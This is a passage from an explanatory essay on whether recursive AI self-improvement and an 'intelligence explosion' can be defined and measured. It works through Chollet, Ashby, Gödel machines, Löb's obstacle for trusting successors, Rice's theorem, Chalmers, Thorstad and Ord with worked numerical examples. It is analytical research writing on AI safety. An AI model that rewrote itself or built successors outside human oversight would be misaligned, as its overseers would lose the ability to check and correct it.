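and intelligence is the average over the scope. The value includes a weight for how much the task matters, which Chollet leaves to the evaluator's judgement. So the critic of the "brain in jar" also ended up with a list of environments and a set of weights.

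The measure allows for self-improvement. Suppose every task has a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.8, and a system has priors of 0.2 and needs experience of 0.6. Its score is 0.8/(0.2 + 0.6) = 1. It then rewrites its learning procedure and needs experience of only 0.2 to reach the same skill, so its score rises to 0.8/(0.2 + 0.2) = 2. The definition doesn't restrict who makes the change, so the system can make it to itself.

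Not every gain in performance would count as a gain in intelligence. Suppose the system instead solves the tasks in advance and stores the answers. It then needs no experience, but the stored answers are now priors. If its priors have risen from 0.2 to 0.8, the denominator is still 0.8 and the score hasn't gone up. In Chollet's full version, the score would fall because little generalising is left to do. By the same reasoning, C might be less intelligent than A if it needed a thousand times as much training to get its higher scores.

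This makes Chollet's measure stricter than a comparison of capability profiles, and closer to what recursive self-improvement requires, since a system that learns more efficiently may also be better at learning how to improve itself. But the evaluator has to choose when to start counting experience, and whatever the system learned before that point counts as priors. If the rewritten system used 10 units of experience to find its new procedure and saves 0.4 units on each task, it recovers those 10 units only after 25 tasks. A test that starts counting after the rewrite would leave them out.

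The formal version also measures priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of computer programs. So nobody can calculate them exactly, and they again depend on the choice of reference machine, although over a limited scope.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. A rewrite could make a system learn faster but end up less skilled. People might then disagree about whether the system had become more intelligent, even if they agreed on how fast each version learned and how skilled it became.

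## Whether a system can change and judge itself

Scores can show that a new version of a system is better than the old one, but not that the system improved itself. In the last example, a system rewrote its own learning procedure. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), would have objected to the words "its own". In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he argued that a machine or an organism cannot change its organization by itself.

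### A rule that was there all along

Ashby used a system's "organization" to mean the rule that takes it from each state to the next. A self-organizing system would have to change this rule by itself, and Ashby argued that no system can. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a web page by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, summarises the argument. If the rule changes when the system reaches a certain state, then the complete rule, including the part about when to change, was the same all along. If an outside input changes the rule, the system didn't do it by itself. And if we count the source of the input as part of the system, the complete rule is fixed again.

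Ashby did not object to calling a system self-organizing when its separate parts form connections. He distinguished this from a change "from a bad organization to a good one", such as a machine's feedback switching from positive to negative (quoted in *On Self-Organization II*, 2020). Of this second kind of change, he wrote, "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense" (quoted in Berrisford, *More on self-organisation varieties*, 2017).

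A small machine of that kind is meant to hold a room at a target temperature. It has a switch that is initially off. While the switch is off, the deviation from the target doubles at every step. When the deviation reaches 8 degrees, the switch turns on and stays on, and the deviation then halves at every step.

| Step | Deviation (degrees) | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | off |
| 1 | 2 | off |
| 2 | 4 | off |
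| 3 | 8 | on |
| 4 | 4 | on |
| 5 | 2 | on |
| 6 | 1 | on |

Someone who records only the deviation sees a bad rule give way to a good one without outside help, but if they also record the switch, they see a single rule that never changes.

Ashby had at first taken the opposite view. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), he complained of a widespread belief that a determinate machine can't reorganize itself. According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), he coined the term "self-organizing system" to show that it can. Shalizi says the 1947 paper explains how a machine's organization can appear to change when some of its variables move in jumps, as the switch does. By 1962 Ashby was stressing that this change is only apparent, and that it can appear only when another machine acts on the first.

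The argument is valid, but it implies that nobody has ever broken a bad habit, because a complete description of the person would already include the conditions under which the habit ends. Shalizi doubts that this is what most people mean by self-organization. The argument also doesn't rule out improvement, since the machine doubles a deviation of 1 degree when the switch is off and halves it when the switch is on.

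### Same processor, different program

In an ordinary computer, it is easy to tell the fixed rule from the changing one. The processor always fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out and moves on to the next. But the program is stored as data in that same memory, so its instructions can overwrite one another, or load and start a new program. The computer then behaves differently even though the processor works as before.

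Berrisford asks whether a Turing machine could change its predefined rules, and what would trigger the change. A universal Turing machine can't change its basic table of rules, but it treats part of its tape as a program, and that program can include instructions for rewriting itself and for when to do so. Berrisford prefers to say that a higher system changes a lower one, as when two tennis players stop their match, agree on a new rule and start again. That describes a single rewrite well, but the higher system needn't be permanent. If one half of a program rewrites the other, and the rewritten half then rewrites the first, the program may end up with none of its original instructions.

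Ashby's problem also arises in the notation V(p, e). Because a policy covers every possible history, a program that rewrites itself after 100 rounds has the same policy before and after the rewrite. That policy has a single score in each environment, which can't improve. To find out whether the rewrite helped, we have to copy the program before and after it, then score both copies from a fresh start in the same environment. The test should block further rewriting. Otherwise the old copy may turn into the new one during the test, and its score would partly reflect the change.

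If the new copy scores higher, and running the old one produced it, the system has improved itself in a modest sense of "self". In this sense, a self is a system with a stated boundary, and what happens inside the boundary at one time produces the program that runs there later. Neither the complete rule nor any particular piece of code has to change or survive. Salvaggio's question about what "self" refers to then becomes a question of where to draw the boundary.

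### What comes from outside

The physicist Heinz von Foerster announced in a 1959 talk that "There are no such things as self-organizing systems!" (first published in 1960 and reprinted in *Understanding Understanding*, 2003). His proof uses entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Suppose a system and its environment are sealed off together from everything else. If the system becomes more orderly, its entropy falls. By the second law of thermodynamics the total can't fall, so the environment's entropy must rise by at least as much. If the system alone is sealed off, its entropy can't fall at all.

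Von Foerster kept the term anyway, for a system that "eats energy and order from its environment". Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* reports that Ashby also came to apply it to an organism and its environment together.

The proof rules out self-organization in an isolated system. It doesn't rule out self-improving machines, because computers draw electricity and give off heat. The proof is also about order, which is different from performance. Even order depends on how a system is described, as Gershenson and Heylighen show in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* with a system that has four possible states. At first the states a1, a2, b1 and b2 have probabilities of 10%, 40%, 10% and 40%. Later the probabilities are 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%. Measured over all four states, entropy has risen from 1.72 to 1.97 bits. But if we record only whether the system is in an "a"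 state or a "b" state, entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.97. It is therefore correct to say that the system has become less orderly under the first description and more orderly under the second.

Gershenson and Heylighen quote Ashby's remark that many properties of organization are "relational between observer and thing". Ashby also regarded "good" as relative to a purpose and a setting. For example, feedback that keeps a room at a steady temperature would be useless in a kettle.

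A system can also depend on its environment for energy without getting its design from it. Von Foerster imagined putting small cubes with magnetized faces into a box and shaking it. If every face has its north pole outwards, the cubes repel each other and don't join up. With another arrangement of poles, they form an elaborate structure. The shaking provides energy but no plan, and the difference in the results comes from the cubes.

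*Self-Organization* (1997), another of Shalizi's pages, offers a definition that fits this case. A process self-organizes if its complexity rises while its inputs are constant or purely random. Complexity here means how much information one needs to predict the process. Shalizi admits he has only the vaguest idea how to distinguish self-organization from organization by something else in harder cases, such as learning. Most AI systems are harder cases because they learn from text people wrote and take tests people set.

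*Dalek* (2026) describes a software machine that can repair itself, reproduce and pass changes on to its descendants. In one experiment, three such machines connect themselves to one another, and when one goes down, a neighbour wakes it. In every experiment, the machine carried out its own improvements, but the decisions about what to change and whether the result was wanted came from outside. Anyone who claims that a system improved itself should therefore list the outside support it had, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* requires.

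### Judging by proof

Principia Cybernetica Web quotes Ashby as saying that every machine performs an act of selection as it goes to equilibrium. But a state can be stable without being good. If a program rewrites itself at random until it reaches a version that can't rewrite anything, it will stay with that version, however badly that version performs.

A self-improving system therefore needs some other criterion. Ashby's homeostat, a machine he devised as a model of adaptation, used a safe range for certain essential variables. When these variables left that range, an upper level of the machine randomly reset the connections in the lower level. The machine recovered if the new connections brought the variables back into range. This required no understanding of the connections, but Ashby had to decide what counted as safe.

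The *Gödel machine*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), instead judges its own rewrites by proof.

1. The designers give the machine a utility function, which measures the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.
2. They also give it axioms that describe its hardware, its starting program and what they assume about its environment.
3. While an ordinary program deals with the environment, another part of the software, the proof searcher, derives theorems from the axioms.
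4. The proof searcher looks for a theorem that says a particular rewrite, made now, has higher expected utility than leaving the current software running and searching on.
5. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 rounds left and now earns 0.5 per round. A candidate program would earn 0.6 per round, but takes 50 rounds to install, during which the machine earns nothing. Then

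switching now: 950 × 0.6 = 570

never switching: 1,000 × 0.5 = 500

To justify the rewrite, the machine must also consider what it might find if it kept searching. Suppose another 100 rounds of searching would produce a program that earns 0.8 per round and takes just as long to install. Continuing to search would be worth 100 × 0.5 + 850 × 0.8 = 730, so the machine should wait. The decision also depends on the time left. With fewer than 300 rounds to go, the first candidate could not make up for the earnings lost during its installation.

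"Better" here means higher expected utility according to the utility function and the axioms. If an axiom about the environment is false, the machine can prove that a rewrite is an improvement and still be wrong. For example, if the candidate really earned only 0.4 per round, switching would bring in 380 instead of the 500 from doing nothing. The machine may replace its utility function, but only after proving that this is worthwhile by the old one, so it can't turn a bad rewrite into an improvement just by changing the measure.

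The Gödel machine itself works out which rewrites meet its standard, though Ashby could still point out, correctly, that people chose the standard and that the hardware follows the same rule throughout. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine has to ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove. Useful proofs about complicated programs in an uncertain world are hard to find, and a later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, relies on tests instead.

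### Seeing oneself from outside

In *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), the blogger Bill Benzon asks how an AI system would work out what code to write, and whether people imagine it looking at its own code from outside, as a programmer would. Most of the post is a conversation with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose replies contain most of the argument. They compare the problem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, on the grounds that a system can't be both the object of an analysis and its framework without leaving something out. They add that a language model's weights are hundreds of billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way programmers read code.

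The modern form of Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem applies to any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and has axioms a program could list. Some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted in such a system. Gödel's proof depends on the system's ability to describe itself, because it encodes statements about the system's own proofs as statements about numbers. A program can likewise read a complete copy of its own code. It may be unable to prove some truths about that code, but the theorem gives no reason to think that "this version sorts lists faster than the last one" is among them.

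An outside viewpoint does not remove the limit either, because a programmer who reasons in a stronger formal system will find that it also leaves some statements undecided. Yet programmers improve software all the time. If incompleteness made it meaningless for a system to improve itself, it would also be meaningless to say that people had improved the system.

The point about unreadable weights is stronger, but it is a practical obstacle to one method of self-improvement. A system that can't read its weights can still train a changed copy and test it. The post says that evolutionary search, which varies designs blindly and keeps the ones that score best, is recursive self-improvement "in a limited and well-defined sense". That is hard to reconcile with the post's title. The remaining complaint, that people supply the criterion, concerns how independent such a system is.

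Another point in the replies is that people became more capable by inventing writing, arithmetic and computers, without examining their own neurons. An AI system could likewise build itself better tools. Whether that would be self-improvement depends on whether the tools count as part of the system, the same question that arises with the astronauts' spacesuits.

### What no checker can always decide

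Majumdar, who proved the earlier theorems on task distributions, also proves that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly and completely, even if the agent runs the procedure on itself. A sound procedure never approves an agent that fails the definition, and a complete one approves every agent that meets it. Majumdar concludes that self-improvement schemes that depend on this kind of certification are ill-posed.

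The theorem draws on Henry Rice's 1953 proof that, apart from trivial cases, no program can always determine whether an arbitrary program's input-output behaviour has a given property. For example, imagine that a checker could always determine whether a program plays chess well. For any program M, we could write a successor that runs M to the end and then plays excellent chess. The successor would play well exactly when M eventually stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

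Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding how programs behave, but we can still prove things about particular programs, such as that a certain sorting program sorts every list correctly. A self-improving system can therefore be designed to accept only successors that it can prove are better. Its procedure is then sound but incomplete, like the Gödel machine's. The system will miss some good successors, but it won't accept a bad one if its axioms are true.

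A system can compare its old and new versions without a proof if time is limited and the list of tasks is finite. Suppose each version gets one second for each of 1,000 puzzles. Running both on every puzzle takes at most 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes, and the result is exact if neither program involves chance. Majumdar's definition of AGI includes a resource budget. If that budget limits running time and the list of tasks is finite, running the agent can settle whether it passes.

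The difficulty returns when the list of tasks is endless and later tasks allow more time. On task n, a program could simulate the first n steps of M and deliberately fail if M has stopped by then. It succeeds at every task only if M never stops, and no general method can determine whether M ever stops.

If the list of tasks is long or endless, a system can test a copy of its successor on a random sample. Passing is evidence but not proof, and the evidence is weaker if the system tries many candidates. A successor that fails 5% of tasks has about a 0.6% chance of passing 100 random tests in a row, so a system that tried 200 such candidates would accept about one of them on average. A system therefore needs stricter tests when it considers more rewrites.

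### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Proof becomes harder when the successor also makes its decisions by proof. The obstacle is a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let P be any statement in its language. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P.

So a consistent T can't prove every statement of the form "if T proves P, then P". If it could, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1.

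Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They consider an agent that acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and that is deciding whether to build a faster successor with the same policy. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor will meet situations that the agent hasn't foreseen. It could try to argue instead that all the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will do only what T proves to be safe, and whatever T proves to be safe is safe. But T can't prove that last claim in general, so the argument fails.

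The agent could start with a stronger system, T₁, which is T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true. T₁ can prove that T is reliable but can't prove the same about itself. Adding four more axioms in the same way gives T₅. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, and so on down to T. That allows five rewrites, each to a weaker logic, which falls well short of what people hope for from recursive self-improvement.

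Löb's theorem blocks this way of justifying a successor, but the successor may still be better. The agent might be able to prove something more specific, such as that a component the rewrite leaves unchanged will block every unsafe action. Or it could rely on good evidence, such as the successor's record in trials. People similarly train students to reason as they do without proof that their own reasoning is sound. But relying on evidence lets small risks add up over many generations. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of introducing a mistake that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such mistake in 100 rewrites is about 63%.

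## What repeated and accelerating improvement requires

Recursive self-improvement only requires each version to be better than the last at designing its successor. General intelligence doesn't have to rise.

### Good's inference without intelligence

Good reached his "intelligence explosion" in a single step, arguing that a machine that outdoes people at everything could also design better machines. Chalmers (2010) spells out the reasoning in *The Singularity*. The machine is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the second will be more intelligent than the first, and the same reasoning applies to the second.

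Chalmers, a philosopher, admits that this makes no sense unless there is such a thing as intelligence and we can compare it between systems. Because many people doubt that, he gives another version that does without it. Let G(x) be how much of some specific capacity, such as programming ability, system x has. Let G′(x) be the most of that capacity that x can give to a system it creates. Chalmers calls G *self-amplifying* if people can create a system with more of it than they have, and if, for any systems a and b in the resulting chain where a has more of it than b,

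G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

This is his *proportionality thesis*. If one designer is 10% better than another, the best system it can create is at least 10% better than the best system the other can create. Suppose people have a programming ability of 100 and can create a system with an ability of 110. That system can create one with at least 121, which can create one with at least 133.1. The forty-ninth system can have more than 100 times human ability.

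Chalmers also needs a link between G and some capacity H that people care about, such as a kind of scientific reasoning. The link can be loose, as long as enough G guarantees any given level of H. Both capacities will then explode unless something such as a war or a lack of interest in building successors stops the systems from using their abilities.

Anyone who accepts that one programmer can be better than another at a stated job already has most of the concepts this argument uses, but its premises may still be false. Chalmers himself considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The versions would keep improving forever, but none would be more than about 21% above the starting level.

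In a reply to 26 commentaries, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers says he is mildly disappointed that nobody focused on the proportionality thesis. He also repeats a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in one of his audiences offered. A superteacher is better at teaching than any existing teacher, and training teachers is a kind of teaching, so superteachers would train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who teach 10% better, and suspects that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns. These are reasons to think the teaching explosion won't happen, but we can still understand what it would be.

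### What the design job leaves open

Defining the environment as "designing a successor" answers the critic who asks what the system is supposed to be better at, but it doesn't show that design ability is a single skill. Building an AI system involves writing code, running experiments, preparing data and judging which ideas are worth trying, and a new version might be better at code but worse at judgement. In this environment, the quality of the finished successor determines how much each skill matters, so nobody has to choose how to weight them.

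Those weights shift as the work changes. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Say a research project takes 100 days, 10 of which need people. If an AI does the other 90 days of work ten times faster, the total falls to 19 days. Another tenfold speed-up cuts it to 10.9 days, and a third only to 10.09. The AI is still getting faster, but its share of the work now takes up very little of the total time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a growth model. As technology advances, research capacity ends up responding at either the rate at which effective computing power grows or the rate at which the shrinking share of human-only tasks stops holding research back, whichever is lower.

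Designing a successor may also get harder with each generation. The fiftieth version has to improve on a much better system than the first version did, and the easy discoveries may be gone. Thorstad's main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the doubling continued only because companies put far more money and people into it. The researchers hadn't become worse at their jobs, so Thorstad concludes that the problem itself had become harder and that replacing human researchers with machines won't remove the difficulty.

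When gains shrink, either the designers have stopped improving or the job has become harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* separates the two by measuring how much harder progress becomes while holding fixed how much a given gain in capability helps research. Chalmers's G′ combines them, since it measures only how good a successor a system can make. To find out whether version 50 is a better designer than version 1, we have to give both the same job.

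The remaining gap is the link to other abilities. Thorstad accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with design ability when he cites the difference between Alan Turing and an average person as evidence for proportionality. Thorstad says many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much less able to design intelligent systems. This objection is stronger against Good's version than against the version with G and H, which doesn't assume that intelligence and design ability are the same. But Thorstad adds that the systems Turing designed may have had no design ability at all, in which case the example doesn't support proportionality for G either.

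In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that get rapidly better at optimising benchmarks for AI research without getting better at most work of economic value. Those systems would be improving themselves recursively, but people outside AI research might barely notice. Chalmers thinks such a gap needn't be permanent, because design ability only has to correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H. For example, a brilliant designer might not be happy but could still build a happy system.

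### A chain with a destination

Judging a designer by its successors is somewhat circular when the successors are also designers. If a good designer is one that produces good designers, "good" is still undefined.

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) avoids this circularity by choosing a target program. The model has a finite set of programs, each of which proposes programs from the same set with fixed probabilities. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the target. The system runs its current program and switches to a proposed program only if that program has a lower score. The scores depend on which switches the system makes, which in turn depend on the scores, so the two must be consistent. Wang proves that consistent scores always exist. One can calculate them by giving the target a score of 0 and then adding the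 other programs one at a time, nearest first.

Wang's example has four programs. The table shows how often each one proposes the others, and its score when the target is program 1. The last column shows its score when the target is program 4.

| Program | Proposes 1, 2, 3, 4 | Steps to program 1 | Steps to program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0 | 37.3 |
| 2 | 75%, 0%, 25%, 0% | 1.33 | 8 |
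| 3 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 0%, 58%, 0%, 42% | 3.06 | 0 |

Program 2 proposes program 1 three times out of four, so it needs 4/3 steps on average. Program 3 has a 25% chance of reaching program 1, a 25% chance of reaching program 2, and a 50% chance of staying where it is. Its score s therefore satisfies s = 1 + 0.25 × 4/3 + 0.5s, which gives s = 8/3.

Changing the target reverses the ranking, so even the ability to improve is relative to a target, and a critic could reasonably ask who chose it. But once someone has chosen the target, "better at producing better programs" has an exact, non-circular meaning.

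Wang also simulated sets of up to about a million randomly generated programs. The system started from a program that proposes all the others with equal probability. The expected number of steps to the target rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of programs. Doubling the number of programs therefore added a roughly constant number of steps, whereas blind guessing would take about twice as long. Wang acknowledges that calculating the scores takes longer than checking every program to find the best one. The model is good evidence that recursive self-improvement is a consistent idea, but not that anyone can do it efficiently.

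### Better and faster

We only need to rank the versions of a system to say that each is better than the last. To say that improvement is speeding up, we also have to compare the sizes of successive gains, which requires a scale with meaningful units. Here are four versions of a system scored on three scales.

| Version | Score s | Base-2 logarithm of s | s/(1 + s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
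| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0.89 |

The versions are in the same order in all three columns, but the gains grow in the first, stay the same in the second and shrink in the third. So even if the versions came out a year apart, we can't tell from the ranking alone whether progress was exponential, linear or slowing down.

Measuring the effort needed for improvement raises the same problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument Thorstad examines, calls the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit *recalcitrance*. Suppose that each step in the table took one team a year. The time needed per unit then falls from a year to three months on the first scale, stays at a year on the second, and rises from 6 years to about 11 on the third. Bostrom's model produces an explosion when recalcitrance falls fast enough, so he and his critics must first agree on a unit.

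Percentages also require a scale with a meaningful zero. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a 100% increase, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68, is a 36% increase. Similarly, an IQ of 110 isn't 10% more intelligence than an IQ of 100, because 100 is just the number that testers assign to the average. This affects Chalmers's argument because the proportionality thesis compares ratios. In the earlier example, programming ability rose from 100 to 110 to 121, a gain of 10% at each step. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, these scores become 2, 2.0414 and 2.0828. The first gain is then 2.07% and the second 2.03%, so the thesis is false on the new scale, although the machines are the same.

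Chalmers acknowledges that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore allows only measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence well enough. But we can rank minds by intuition more reliably than we can measure the gaps between them. He describes superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which compares two gaps. Most people would agree that the human is more intelligent than the mouse, without having a clear idea how to measure the same distance above the human.

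### Infinity by a certain date

The most dramatic forecasts have intelligence reaching infinity by a certain date. For example, if a score A starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, then

A = 1/(1 − t)

which is 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99, and infinite at t = 1. The logarithm of A also becomes infinite at t = 1. But A/(1 + A) equals 1/(2 − t), which rises from 0.5 to 1 over the same period without doing anything remarkable. A finite date for infinity therefore survives a change to any other scale that has no ceiling, and disappears on a scale that has one. The scores V(p, e) in the earlier examples run from 0 to 1, so no system could explode by that measure.

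Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. If a quantity A grows at a rate of A times its natural logarithm, it follows a double exponential, which is finite at every date. Models that set the growth rate equal to a power of A cannot produce such growth, because any power above 1 makes A infinite in finite time. Whether growth is faster than exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it, since the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential.

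Another of Ord's results depends much less on the choice of scale. It concerns the *generation time*, which is how long the system takes to produce a better version of itself. If that takes at least a week, there can be at most 52 new versions in a year, and if every version has a finite score, so does the last. A score can become infinite by a certain date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, in which case even equal gains can be enough. In a 1996 scenario of Yudkowsky's that Chalmers quotes, AI researchers double their own computing speed after two years, again after one year, again after six months, and so on. They would complete infinitely many doublings in four years.

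This is physically impossible, and Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects it. He treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before that date.

### Units that don't come from the score

Claiming that improvement is accelerating requires units from outside the scale of intelligence, such as time, money, computing power or the number of problems solved. METR's time horizon, for example, uses the time that tasks take human experts. Good had already used cost when he wrote that he thought people who could build a machine with ordinary human abilities could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost".

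Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. They say the computing power needed to reach the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That number doesn't depend on any scale of intelligence, because GPT-2's performance serves only as a fixed reference point. Ord says that models of this kind describe an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, and that the lack of a model of an actual intelligence explosion remains an important gap.

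Even so, acceleration can be defined precisely in terms of efficiency alone. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more people or computing power. In their basic model, this happens only if a 1% rise in efficiency raises the pace of further efficiency gains by more than 1%. Part of this effect is direct, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The rest comes from more capable AI models helping with the research.

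Suppose the direct effect is 0.5%. Suppose also that a 1% rise in efficiency makes the AI 0.4% more capable, and that each 1% of capability speeds up research by 1.5%. The total is

0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.1

so the acceleration sustains itself. Now measure capability by its square root instead. The 0.4 becomes 0.2 and the 1.5 becomes 3, but their product is still 0.6 and the total is still 1.1. The units of capability cancel, because capability is only an intermediate step between efficiency and more efficiency. People can therefore agree that efficiency is accelerating even if they disagree about how to measure capability. They may still disagree about whether capability itself is accelerating.

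Cunningham and colleagues fitted their model to data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since the launch of coding agents is 9%, though they think it has been rising. Halving the size of a point would halve both percentages, at least approximately, and leave the conclusion unchanged.

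Sceptics also have to be careful about scales. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and he reasonably asks what that could mean. He argues that exponential growth in computing has brought linear gains at best, for example in chess ratings. Genewein and colleagues also say progress would be slow if linear growth in capabilities required exponential growth in computing.

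But chess ratings are already logarithmic. Under the Elo system, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, counting a draw as half a win. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in rating and exponentially in odds. Thorstad is right that a computer 33 million times faster isn't obviously 33 million times more intelligent, but his chess evidence doesn't show that the growth is really linear, because the people who designed the rating system chose that scale.

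Thorstad calls doubts about general intelligence "well taken" but controversial, and grants the concept for the sake of argument so that he can attack the growth assumptions. His points about harder problems and bottlenecks don't depend on a scale of intelligence, because they are reasons to expect smaller gains for the same money or research effort.

### Speed, seen from inside and outside

Time is a natural outside unit, but if a system runs faster, it is unclear whose time to use. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers, Marcus Hutter distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence and asked what each would look like to participants and to observers.

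If a simulated town's inhabitants and surroundings all started to run a thousand times faster, their clocks would speed up too, so nobody in the town could detect the change. An outside observer would see the inhabitants do a thousand hours' work in one hour, but measured by the town's clocks, they would not have improved.

In the 2010 paper, Chalmers treated speed and intelligence as independent, so a system that only ran faster would be no more intelligent. In his reply, he concedes to Hutter that the boundary is hard to draw. He imagines a being that does as much in one second as hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if it used no new methods. He suggests distinguishing faster running from better algorithms, which is usually possible, and then stipulating which counts as greater intelligence.

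The environment often makes the stipulation unnecessary. In a chess game with a clock, a program that searches twice as fast can look further ahead before each move, so extra speed can raise its score. In a game without a time limit, if the program always searched to a fixed depth, it would make the same moves, only sooner.

Chalmers also doubts that a real speed explosion would go unnoticed from inside, because some processes in the world would probably not speed up, and a fast system could compare itself with them. The system might also have to wait for those processes, just as a researcher who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for a crop to grow.

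## What happens when the environment changes too

A system that improves may also change its surroundings. Suppose a trading program finds a pattern in share prices and rewrites itself to exploit it. Once it trades on the pattern, the pattern fades and rival programs adapt, so its next rewrite has to succeed in a different market. If this happens every time, each version may be better than the last in the market it faces, but a long run of such improvements may produce no overall improvement. This objection is harder to answer than Chollet's claim that mind and environment must grow together, because it holds even if every step is a real improvement.

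### Two parts of a change in score

We can run the old and new versions of a system in both the old and new environments, which gives four scores.

| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| New agent | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Someone who just watches the system sees its score fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Write p and q for the old and new agents, and e and f for the old and new environments. Then

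V(q, f) − V(p, e) = [V(q, e) − V(p, e)] + [V(q, f) − V(q, e)]

−0.1 = 0.2 − 0.3

The change in the agent added 0.2 to the score, and the change in the environment subtracted 0.3. The agent's contribution is also 0.2 if we measure it in the new environment (0.5 − 0.3). The new agent is better in both environments, so the system improved even though its score fell.

Now suppose the new agent scores only 0.25 in the new environment. The agent's part is still +0.2 in the old environment but −0.05 in the new one, so whether the new agent is better overall depends on how the two environments are weighted. Weighting them equally gives +0.075. The new agent ranks higher only if the old environment gets more than 20% of the weight, and someone who has to use the system from now on may give the old environment no weight.

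A changing environment raises the same problem as a list of tasks, with dates in place of tasks. The 2h bound no longer helps because the scores themselves change.

We also can't tell from the split whether the rewrite was worth making. If the trading program spoiled its own market, its owner may regret the rewrite even though the new version would earn more than the old one in either the original market or the spoiled one. To find out, we would need to start two copies of the market from the same point, let one version trade in each for a year, and compare their earnings. This comparison treats the market's reactions as part of one environment with the same rules for both versions. It is easy to run in a simulation, but nobody can copy a real market.

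### Selection in a deteriorating environment

Biologists have a much older version of this split. In 1930 the geneticist and statistician R. A. Fisher argued in his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. A variance can't be negative, so fitness apparently never falls. But fitness here is a rate of population growth, and Fisher knew that its average has to stay near zero, because a species that kept growing would overrun the earth and one that kept shrinking would die out.

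Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that Fisher had meant only the part of the change due to natural selection. Let Q be how common a gene variant is and b how much it contributes to fitness under present conditions. Average fitness is then the sum of bQ over all variants. If Q′ and b′ are the values an instant later,

selection's part = Σ bQ′ − Σ bQ

environment's part = Σ b′Q′ − Σ bQ′

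The two parts add up to the total change. Under Fisher's theorem, selection's part per unit of time equals the additive genetic variance, the variation in fitness due to the separate effects of the gene variants. Fisher counted everything else as environment, including the weather, crowding, other species and even the way genes affect one another.

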